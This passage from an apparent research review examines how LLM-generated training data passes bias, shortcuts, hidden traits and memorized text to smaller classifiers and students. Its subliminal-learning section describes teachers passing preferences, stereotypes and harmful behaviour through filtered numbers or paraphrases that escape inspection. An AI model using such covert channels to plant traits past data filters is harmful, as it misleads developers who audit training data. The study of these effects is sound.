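In a controlled experiment on bias transfer, researchers change only the training text and test the resulting models on the same data. Such experiments have measured overall accuracy, unequal errors between groups, and reliance on shortcuts. Summaries often merge these outcomes, although each can change without the others.

Suppose a share $\pi_g$ of the test texts concerns group $g$, and the classifier gets a fraction $a_g$ of those texts right. Its overall accuracy is

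$$A = \sum_g \pi_g\, a_g,$$

and its errors are unequal if the $a_g$ differ. Take a test set with equal numbers of men's and women's biographies, and a classifier that is right on 80% of each. If new training data moves those figures to 84% and 76%, overall accuracy is still 80%, but there is now a gap of 8 points. Accuracy can also fall by the same amount for everyone, which is a real loss but creates no gap.

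A classifier relies on a *shortcut* when it uses a cue that usually accompanies the label but does not justify it, like the group's name in the toxicity example. An ordinary test set can fail to reveal this because the cue tends to predict the label there too. Detecting a shortcut requires texts where the cue suggests the wrong label, such as friendly comments that name the group.

### The bias inheritance study

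Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed of these experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. (They are a different team from the one that compared objective and subjective tasks.) They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, write training examples, then fine-tuned the same model on a mix of those examples and real ones. They call bias that spreads or grows through such training "bias inheritance".

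In the gender experiments, the model predicted a person's profession from a short biography. The real biographies came from BiasinBios, a collection gathered from the web, and covered architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers, with equal numbers of men and women. Each training set held 3,600 biographies, of which Llama wrote 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%.

The researchers used six kinds of prompt, one for each kind of bias they studied. Three described a single person. The other three described two colleagues and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one", which forces a comparison. In each set, one prompt stated gender, another stated gender, age and culture, and the third gave only names. None of them asked for stereotypes. A seventh, neutral prompt named only the profession, as a developer with no interest in gender would.

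Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,800 real biographies, half of them men's. Accuracy rose for men's biographies and fell for women's with every kind of prompt and every share of generated text. The reported p-values are $7.7 \times 10^{-6}$ for men's biographies, $6.6 \times 10^{-10}$ for women's and $9.6 \times 10^{-15}$ for the comparison between the two, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The p-values don't measure how many points of accuracy women's biographies lost, and the paper plots the accuracies without tabulating them.

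The reason for the gap is unclear. Li and colleagues suggest that men dominate Llama's original training text and that the generated biographies strengthened this leaning. But when they counted the people in the biographies from the neutral prompt, women outnumbered men in every profession except architect, including professor and software engineer. A shortage of women in the generated text therefore cannot explain the loss. The explanation from the toxicity example also fits poorly. If gender itself had become a clue, being male would have pointed to "architect" and misled the model about men in the other professions, so at least some of the damage should have fallen on men. A developer who had counted men and women before training would probably have expected the opposite result.

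Prompts that compared two people reduced accuracy on women's biographies more than prompts about one person. Across the tasks, the worst effects came from comparisons that stated gender and from prompts that gave a single name. The single-name prompt, as printed, does not mention the profession that the model has to learn to predict. If some of those biographies did not match their labels, the harm may partly reflect wrong labels rather than bias.

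A larger problem is that the "bias ratio" used by Li and colleagues is the share of generated text, not a measure of how biased that text is. Raising it gives the model more generated text and less real text. The gap between men and women also appeared with the neutral prompt, which is the closest thing to a control. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of mentioning identity from the effect of generated text in general. This offers developers little reassurance, since the neutral prompt most resembles ordinary practice.

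The researchers also trained repeatedly, mixing fresh real biographies with an equal amount of text from the neutral prompt in each round. Early on, accuracy had risen for men's biographies and the gap between men's and women's had widened, but over several rounds accuracy fell for both.

### Other tasks and other models in the same study

Li and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models to recommend salaries and to choose whom to hire from eight names. Recommended salaries rose for both sexes, but more for men, with every kind of prompt except the one that compared two names. In hiring, the models chose Spanish names more often and Arabic names less often, and the neutral prompt led to the widest disparities. The profession task is closer to the usual use of synthetic text, because a classifier with fixed categories does not write such recommendations.

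The experiments on culture used a training set of 2,833 multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. In the real part of the set, the correct answer was the average human answer. In the generated part, Llama either answered as a person from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture, or judged which of two people would agree more with a statement. The researchers then had the model classify 16,980 texts from 16 public test sets.

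Nine of the test sets concern offensive language, hate speech, spam and vulgarity. On these, macro F1 generally rose when generated text made up 10% or 20% of the training set, and for the Spanish sets it rose even at 50%. The other seven concern insults and bias against particular groups, such as homophobia and misogyny. Scores on those seven fell even at small shares of generated text and kept falling as the share grew. The p-values are 0.013 for the nine and $8.4 \times 10^{-24}$ for the seven, so the evidence for the improvement is much weaker than for the decline.

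These results do not show that a little biased text helps with tasks unrelated to the bias. Li and colleagues describe the nine test sets as "indirectly" related to it, but the distinction between directly and indirectly related sets is unclear. One of the nine was built to identify misogyny, and another covers hate against immigrants and women. The scores are also averaged over each culture's test sets, so they measure overall performance, not differences in errors between groups within a test set. The changes are side effects of training the model on survey answers rather than examples of abuse, whereas a developer normally trains a classifier on examples of its own task.

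The direction of the effect is hard to predict because it differed between models. In a larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the researchers replaced half of 89,600 real biographies from seven professions with generated ones. Recommended salaries then fell for men and rose for women, the reverse of the main salary result with Llama, and the model also chose men less often in hiring. Li and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training for fairness had made the model favour women and that its own text strengthened this tendency, but they did not test this explanation. Among smaller models, Qwen models shifted against women on both salaries and hiring, while DeepSeek-R1-7B shifted the other way. Larger Qwen models generally had wider salary gaps than smaller ones.

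The main limit is that nearly all of these results describe a model trained on its own output. The researchers left training on another model's text for future work. Llama-3.1-8B is also about 70 times the size of a standard BERT model and can write text. A small classifier starts with different biases from the model that generated its training text, and may respond differently to that text. The study is therefore good evidence that generated text can shift errors between groups, but only indirect evidence about the size or direction of the shift in a BERT-type classifier. Li and colleagues also tried putting a warning before generated text, masking words for groups, and adding a training penalty, but none of these corrections worked in every setting.

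### Hate-speech classifiers and the groups under attack

Experiments on hate speech come closer to the usual procedure, because several train a BERT-type classifier on another model's text and report scores for each targeted group. They mostly aim to reduce unequal errors between groups. Real hate-speech datasets contain many posts about race and gender but few about religion, disability or age, and generated text can supply more of those.

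Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, started with 1,000 real social media posts and aimed to add 30,000 generated ones. They used four small open models to generate posts, two from the OPT family and two from the T5 family, each with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Half of the prompts named a target category, such as religion, and they requested equal numbers of posts for each of seven categories. The other half specified only whether the post should be hateful or ordinary. They trained a classifier on the 1,000 real posts and discarded any generated post whose intended label differed from the classifier's. They then trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the real and remaining generated posts together.

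Trained only on real posts, the classifier had an F1 for hateful posts of 0.76 on sexuality and 0.49 on religion, a gap of 27 points. Adding most kinds of generated text raised the scores, but Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which takes much less computation, did better for every category except age. EDA swaps, deletes and inserts words in the real posts and replaces some with synonyms. It raised F1 on religion to 0.60 and narrowed the gap between the best and worst categories to 22 points. An even mix of EDA text and generated text gave the best results overall.

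Naming the target category in the prompt helped somewhat on religion when the researchers had first fine-tuned the generator on real posts. F1 was higher for all four generators, by 0.5 to 7.4 points, but scores also varied by several points between runs. The effect was mixed when the researchers put three example posts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. One reason may be that the generated posts often didn't match the requested category. In a hand check, 36% to 66% of posts matched, depending on the setup, a far lower share than for GPT-3.5 with AttrPrompt's requests.

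In the hand check, annotators judged all the text from one T5 setup to be nonsense. Adding that text to the real posts still raised macro F1 from 0.773 to 0.798, the highest score for any generated text used without EDA. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned from the content of synthetic text, whether that content is informative or biased.

Casula and Tonelli also used HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, to test the classifiers trained on EDA text. Each sentence they used mentions a group. The table compares four classifiers. The first score is macro F1 on real posts, and the others are F1 for hateful sentences in HateCheck.

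| Training data | Real posts | Women | Trans people | Gay people | Black people | Disabled people | Muslims | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real posts | 0.773 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Real posts and EDA | 0.799 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Real posts, EDA and T5 text | 0.805 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
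| Real posts, EDA and OPT text | 0.777 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

In both rows with generated text, the researchers had fine-tuned the generator and named the target category. The classifier trained with T5 text scored highest on real posts, but on HateCheck it did worse for every group than the one trained with EDA alone. The classifier trained with OPT text had the lowest score on real posts of any mixture with EDA, but the highest on HateCheck for all seven groups. A developer choosing between these two classifiers by their scores on real posts would have picked the one that missed more of the plainly worded hate. HateCheck's sentences are artificial, and the scores varied widely between runs, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

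The table also shows that the gap between groups is not enough to judge a classifier. The classifier trained only on real posts has the smallest gap, 15 points, because it does badly for every group.

### PersonaHate

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used newer generators and far more text in *PersonaHate*. They asked eight models for short monologues by invented characters about 34 groups, with both positive and negative views. Three of the generators were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and five were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models produced 791,283 usable texts. The labels came from six automated judges rather than from the prompts, and a text counted as hateful if at least four judges voted that it was.

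Before balancing, the judges called 27.0% of the texts about Jews hateful, but only 3.5% of those about atheists. A classifier trained on the whole corpus could have learned to treat a mention of Jews as a sign of hate. The researchers instead selected up to 1,000 hateful texts for each group and an equal number of non-hateful ones, for a total of 67,452. A DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters, trained only on this set, reached an average F1 of 77.5% on four benchmarks, three of which consist of posts by people. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.6% on the same benchmarks.

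To learn which part of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa on smaller selections with equal numbers of hateful and other texts.

| Training examples | Generators | Groups | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 70.8% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 34 | 72.6% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 72.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 34 | 74.7% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 76.4% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 10 | 74.3% |
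| 34,000 | 8 | 17 | 75.6% |
| 51,000 | 1 | 34 | 76.5% |
| 67,000 | 8 | 34 | 77.6% |

(The paper's running text gives different scores for some of these comparisons, but the table's agree with its significance tests.)

Using more generators helped mainly when the dataset was small. With 10,000 examples on five groups, using eight generators instead of one improved results by about 4 points. With all 34 groups and more than 50,000 examples, the difference was only about 1 point, even though the set from eight generators was also larger. If the quirks of a single generator had badly distorted what the classifier learned, the difference should have been larger.

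The benefit of covering more groups is less certain. Zhang and colleagues report that it added 10.2 points, but this figure seems to come from comparing 2,000 examples on one group with 10,000 examples on 34 groups. When both sets had 10,000 examples, going from five groups to 34 added 2.3 points. A set of 10,000 examples on five groups also gave a better score than a set of 34,000 on 17 groups.

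All these scores are averages over benchmarks and describe overall performance. To measure errors by group, the researchers used a different model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small text-generating model. They picked 12 groups on which it did badly without training, with F1 scores from 10% to 39%. After training on the full set, its scores ranged from 67% for Asian people to 88% for immigrants, which narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from 30 points to 21. Training on about 2,000 examples about a single group helped less for all 12 groups, but the full set was more than 30 times as large, so its breadth may not be the reason. The test texts for this comparison were also machine-written.

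The researchers also tested BERT-type models on six newer topics of hate. They took two versions of RoBERTa already trained on hate speech and gave each 540 more examples, generated and labelled in the same way. One model's overall F1 rose from 63% to 70%, and its gap between topics shrank from 35 points to 22. The other's F1 rose from 61% to 73%, and its gap shrank from 36 points to 18. Both models improved on the only two topics defined by the group under attack, hate against Asian people and ageism. The gains were much larger on ageism, where both models had been weak.

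These results show that balanced synthetic text can reduce unequal errors. They provide little evidence about the effect of unbalanced text, because every training set compared was balanced between hateful and other texts, and the researchers report no comparison with the raw corpus.

Balancing by group and label can also leave the label correlated with which model wrote the text. According to the counts in *PersonaHate*, the three commercial models wrote about 5% of the hateful texts in the corpus and about 23% of the non-hateful ones, because they refused more often and wrote milder monologues. If the researchers selected texts at random within each group and label, only about one in five of the commercial models' texts in the balanced set would be hateful. A commercial model's style would then be evidence that a text is not hateful. This might not matter for a filter that judges posts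 by people, but it could matter for one that has to judge machine-written hate.

### Lower accuracy and unstable predictions

Lower accuracy can have causes other than bias against a group. The clearest example comes from an experiment that used no synthetic text. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained RoBERTa on real texts labeled by the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They compared the results with those from training on the datasets' original labels, and repeated each training run five times.

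| Task | Accuracy: original labels | 3B labels | 7B labels | Same prediction in all five runs: original labels | 3B labels | 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 89.7% | 86.6% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% | 95.2% | 70.1% | 69.4% |
| Political manifestos | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 82.0% | 50.0% | 30.5% |
| Toxic tweets | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 88.5% | 47.4% | 77.5% |

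The loss was negligible for film reviews and large for manifestos. A bigger labelling model did not always help, and on toxic tweets its labels produced a worse classifier than the smaller model's. Lu and Smith found that scores levelled off earlier with model labels as the training set grew. As with synthetic examples, more data only makes the classifier match the model it learns from more closely, including its errors.

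Lu and Smith also checked errors by hand and found that the labelling model and the classifier both did worst on "minority classes", which are rare labels, such as hate speech in a dataset of mostly offensive tweets. This is evidence that the labelling model's errors reach the classifier, but it doesn't show that the classifier treats any group of people worse.

With labels from the 7B model, only 30.5% of the manifesto passages received the same prediction in all five runs. A gap between groups in one trained classifier might therefore shrink or reverse in the next, even with identical training data. Researchers need to compare errors by group across several training runs before they can attribute a difference to the generator.

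The labelling model was inconsistent on many of the harmful labels. Lu and Smith varied the examples in the 7B model's prompt and restored the original label wherever the model's answer changed. This raised accuracy on manifestos from 71.5% to 81.6%, close to the 83.6% from original labels. The method requires extra model calls and human labels, and it cannot catch a bias that the labelling model applies consistently, because the answer does not change.

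Training on fully synthetic text does not always reduce accuracy much. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) studied the detection of cyberbullying among pre-adolescents, where real data is scarce and unpleasant to label. Their real data was 2,192 messages, 30.3% of them harmful, from WhatsApp groups in which students had acted out bullying. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Grok-2 wrote new conversations and then labelled each message. A classifier trained on the synthetic messages performed nearly as well as one trained on the real messages, and adding synthetic messages to real ones improved results with all three generators.

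The test set had only 439 messages, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Kazemi and colleagues also merged sexism, racism, body shaming and other kinds of abuse into a single "harmful" label. A classifier could score well overall on that label by catching most of the body shaming while missing much of the racism.

### How close these experiments come to ordinary practice

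Developers usually train a small *encoder* on text written by a commercial model. An encoder, such as BERT, turns text into numbers for classification and does not write text. A direct test of bias transfer would train an encoder on a commercial model's text, preferably on skewed and balanced versions of the same text, and report the encoder's errors for each group.

None of the experiments described so far does all of this. Li and colleagues report errors by gender, but for a large model trained on its own text. Casula and Tonelli report errors by group for an encoder, but they used small open models to generate the text. Kazemi and colleagues used commercial generators but reported only overall scores for harm detection. *PersonaHate* comes closest. Its encoders were trained partly on text from commercial models, and the researchers report errors by topic. However, open models wrote most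 of the hateful examples, and the researchers balanced the data to prevent the skew that a test of transfer would need.

### Whether synthetic text strengthens a shortcut

*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tested directly for a shortcut in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Models often learn to answer "implies" when every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. That answer is wrong for a pair such as "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". A test set called HANS contains many pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, while the standard benchmark, MultiNLI, contains few.

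The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI to write new sentence pairs and other copies to classify them. They first trained the classifiers on between zero and 391,722 real examples, then trained each on up to 73,080 more, which were either real, synthetic or deliberately biased. The biased set consisted of synthetic pairs selected so that all the "implies" examples had complete word overlap and none of the others did.

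Zhang and Pavlick expected ordinary synthetic text to raise scores on MultiNLI and lower them on HANS. This happened clearly for only one of the six starting points, the classifier already trained on 20,000 real examples. In most settings, adding real data helped HANS scores more than adding synthetic data, or hurt them less, but the difference was smaller than they had expected. Training on the deliberately biased set drove accuracy toward zero on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

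Counts of word overlap help to explain the difference. The generator made complete overlap more than twice as common, raising it from 0.6% of the real examples to 1.5% of the synthetic ones, but overlap was hardly more informative about the label. "Implies" was the right label for 90% of the overlapping pairs in the real data and 92% in the synthetic data. In the biased set, overlap occurred in a third of the examples and predicted the label every time.

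This experiment tested only one shortcut, and the generator and classifier were again copies of the same model, so the result may not carry over to words for groups of people. Still, it suggests that a cue's frequency matters as well as how well it predicts the label. In the invented toxicity dataset, the group's name appears in 22.5% of the comments, and 89% of those comments are toxic. That cue is about as reliable as word overlap in the ordinary synthetic set, but 15 times as common. Zhang and Pavlick tested nothing between their two extremes.

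## Experiments on traits carried by text that does not mention them

A developer who suspects a cue can count it if it is visible in the text, such as a group's name or the overlap between two sentences. Some traits pass from one model to another without a visible cue. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) defines *subliminal learning* as a student model picking up a trait of its teacher from training data that has nothing to do with the trait. If this happened in small classifiers, a developer could delete every mention of a group from the synthetic text and still end up with a classifier biased against that group.

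### The original experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. They told a language model in a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before each conversation) that it loved owls, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 ways. The fine-tuned copy chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, as Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026).

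A "preference" here is only a tendency to name the animal when asked. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. They also found that a teacher fine-tuned to behave harmfully could pass on that behaviour through numbers, even after they removed numbers with bad associations.

### Why the starting model matters

Dubiński and colleagues note that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a student built on a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explain this with an argument about gradient descent.

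Suppose that teacher and student both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and that acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any input $x$, the teacher's outputs then change by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student minimizes half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step with learning rate $\epsilon$ is

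$$\Delta_S \approx \epsilon\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \epsilon\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's weights therefore move partly in the teacher's direction, whatever $x$ is about, unless the trait left the outputs on $x$ unchanged. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, and $\Delta_T$ has no particular meaning for its weights. Its outputs also differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait.

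*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the argument guarantees only the first step near the shared starting point, while real training takes many steps. In the owl experiment, the teacher had a system prompt and unchanged weights, so the argument applies there only by analogy.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs. The teacher learns to recognize handwritten digits using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the same weights and learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it can then recognize digits. Both sets of outputs depend on the same inner layers, so matching one set changes the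 other. This is the closest existing experiment to a test on a text classifier, but the student copied the teacher's numerical outputs and shared its starting weights, while a BERT-type model trained on a commercial model's sentences does neither.

For language models, Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest that the signal depends on accidental connections in the weights. A prompt about owls slightly shifts which numbers the teacher writes, and training on those numbers shifts a student toward owls only if its weights contain the same accidental connections. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if the connections were meaningful.

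Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more specific explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Such a vector made a model better at predicting its own teacher's number lists, but vectors from an OLMo model made predictions of a Qwen teacher's lists worse. Hadley and Gultepe could not reproduce the effect by training only a vector on data from a prompted teacher, so the mechanism remains disputed. Under either explanation, transfer should be much weaker between unrelated models.

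### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues used ordinary prose with its meaning fixed in advance, because lists of numbers are unlike anything a developer would use to train a text classifier. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, for example about how microscopes work. GPT-4.1 nano, with a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times. The researchers kept only paraphrases that another model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and removed any that contained words linked to the animal. They fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on paraphrases that GPT-4.1 nano wrote without the system prompt.

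The preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than in the comparison model, and the preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. The effects for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

Gisler and colleagues then had the teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted its favourite animal. The student's preference for the animal still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant rise, so frequent mentions of the animal do not explain the result. A second model classified only about 0.3% of the dolphin paraphrases as softening or reversing the insult, which is probably too few to account for the 18-point rise, though no person checked the paraphrases systematically.

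Harmful traits can transfer in this way, as well as harmless ones such as a favourite animal. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that a student model can pick up social stereotypes about a group from text filtered to remove references to that group.

### Students from a different family

The paraphrase study used the same model as teacher and student. A developer who fine-tunes a BERT-type model on text by GPT or Claude is using two different models, so the best evidence for that case comes from experiments in which the teacher and student differ.

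Feng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats and had it write one million number sequences. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen and a Llama model of similar size on those sequences. The fine-tuned Qwen named the cat as its favourite animal in 57 to 80% of answers, depending on the training settings. The fine-tuned Llama did so in a few percent of answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Feng and colleagues ran each setting only once, but two repeated runs per model on 200,000 of the sequences showed the same gap between Qwen and Llama.

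So transfer between families is possible, at least through numbers, but weak. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) studied the condition more closely with small models whose training history is public. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters and is close to BERT in size but, unlike BERT, generates text. They varied what teacher and student had in common and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. The control students were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

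| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

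The last row represents 774 runs, and chance alone would rarely have given more than 229, so a shared starting model is not strictly necessary for transfer. But the medians describe only the runs that beat every control, so the typical effect between different models was smaller still. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that damaged the student's ability to model ordinary language, which a developer would try to avoid.

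Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. In the Pythia models, these lists kept 40–92% of the effect within the same model, while in OLMo they kept 5–36%. So in some small models, the signal lies partly in how often each number appears. Comparing the lists with an unbiased teacher's output could reveal the difference in frequencies, but nobody reading the lists would connect it with an animal.

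Sharing a starting model mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. One reason is that the full probabilities cover animal words, even when no such word appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues left the animal words out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply. A classifier trained on finished sentences is not given these probabilities.

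Traits can pass between model families more easily through prose than through numbers, apparently because prose is hard to filter completely. In work by Draganov and colleagues, a teacher with a preference for something such as Catholicism answered everyday instructions, and students from other families acquired the preference from the filtered answers. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the Catholicism answers contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A newer judging model rejected about half of the sampled answers with such words and 2% of the others. When that model filtered a new set of answers, students named Catholicism about half as often in one setting.

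The remaining hints are faint but visible in the text, so a BERT-type classifier could learn from them without sharing any weights with the generator. A small classifier would more plausibly acquire a trait this way than through a signal that only a copy of the generator can detect.

### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction to it:

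$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 adjustable numbers, while full fine-tuning would adjust a million.

Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. With 10,000 examples, transfer was strongest at middling LoRA ranks, weak at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

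A second reason Nief and colleagues called the effect fragile is that students mostly showed the preference only when the test used the same system prompt as training. In one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the original prompt and in 13% with an empty one.

Feng and colleagues replied in November that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly and the peak at middle ranks disappeared. With about 26,000 sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat in 3% of answers, against 87% for a rank-1 student. Full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 different sequences, but repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect. Tang and colleagues separately found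 transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M.

These results refute the claim that LoRA is necessary. They do not resolve the point about prompts, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default system prompt as in training. Feng and colleagues also generally chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer. When they instead chose the rates at which students best predicted unseen number lists, which is closer to what a developer would do, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

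### What this means for a small classifier

We found no test of subliminal learning in an encoder text classifier. The language models in all these studies, including the small Pythia models, generate text, so any conclusion about BERT-type classifiers is an inference.

Three differences make a strong effect unlikely. The classifier usually starts from weights unrelated to the generator's. Developers often fine-tune all of a small model's weights. They also often use far fewer than 500,000 examples (*PersonaHate* used 67,452 texts), although the number needed could be quite different for a small model.

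The third difference is that the student in subliminal learning learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, and the gradient argument relies on this. A classifier trained on synthetic text learns to predict labels, so a quirk in the generator's writing can help it only as an ordinary shortcut, though possibly one that no human reader would notice.

The risk is greater when the large model supplies the labels, because the classifier then learns to copy the large model's outputs. It is greater still if the classifier is a copy of the labelling model, fine-tuned with LoRA. This setup is close to the original experiment, except that a label carries much less information than a list of numbers.

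A direct test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could have a generator write labelled reviews twice, once with a system prompt expressing dislike of some group and once without, and remove every text that hints at the group. They could then train several BERT-type classifiers on each set and compare their errors on real texts that mention the group. Adding a classifier built on the generator's own starting weights would show whether the shared-model condition also matters for classification.

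## Experiments on whether memorized passages reach the smaller model

A copied passage is easier to trace than a hidden preference because researchers know exactly which words to look for. In the usual experiment, a teacher model memorizes part of a dataset, a smaller student model trains on the teacher's output, and researchers check which passages the student can reproduce. The students all generate text, as in the experiments on hidden traits.

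### The 50-token test

Take a training passage $x$ of at least 100 tokens. The researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and let it continue, always picking the most probable next token instead of drawing at random. If $G$ stands for the model's continuation, the passage counts as memorized when

$$G(x_{1:50}) = x_{51:100}.$$

A passage with even one changed word fails this test. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that string matching, even when it allows small differences, misses at least 90% of the training data that a model can recognizably reproduce. Their broader count includes cases such as a maths problem with altered numbers, which are not always copying in the sense that matters for copyright. However, the test makes reproduction easier than an ordinary request for training examples would, because it supplies the true opening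 of the passage.

A small model trained directly on the original dataset memorizes some passages without any teacher, so the researchers compare the student's score with that of a *baseline*, a model of the same size trained this way. A passage counts as inherited if the teacher and the student both reproduce it and the baseline does not.

### What a student takes over from its teacher

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the teacher, on one million web passages. They then trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same passages. One copy, the baseline, learned to predict each next token, while the other, the student, learned to match the teacher's probabilities for that token. They repeated the experiment with other data and other model families.

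| Models and data | Memorized by teacher | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web pages | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, Wikipedia articles | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, synthetic text | 0.05% | 0.0091% | 0.0012% |
| OLMo-2, web pages | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, web pages | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

The student memorized less than the baseline every time. It also produced fewer near-matches in the main experiment, 502 compared with the baseline's 1,104.

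In that experiment, the teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the baseline had not, and the student inherited 18 of them (0.9%). Nearly everything else the student memorized (676 of 706 passages) was text that both other models had also memorized. These passages compress well and are easy to predict. Such text tends to be formulaic, so it is probably less likely to be protected by copyright than a page of a novel.

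The figure of 18 is not a general rate, though. Inherited passages made up about 3% of what the student memorized in the main experiment, but 13% for OLMo-2 and 27% for Qwen-3. For Qwen-3, that is roughly 700 inherited passages per million.

Borkar and colleagues explain the student's low rate by what each kind of training penalizes. The baseline pays a penalty of $-\log q(w)$, where $q(w)$ is the probability it gives to the actual next token $w$, and only complete certainty brings this to zero. A small model can therefore end up memorizing a passage it is otherwise unsure about. The student's penalty is

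$$\sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p$ is the teacher's distribution over all tokens $v$. A student too small to match the teacher's certainty can spread its probability over several tokens at a tolerable cost. On the 696 passages that the teacher and baseline memorized and the student did not, the student's predictions were indeed uncertain.

### Training on finished text

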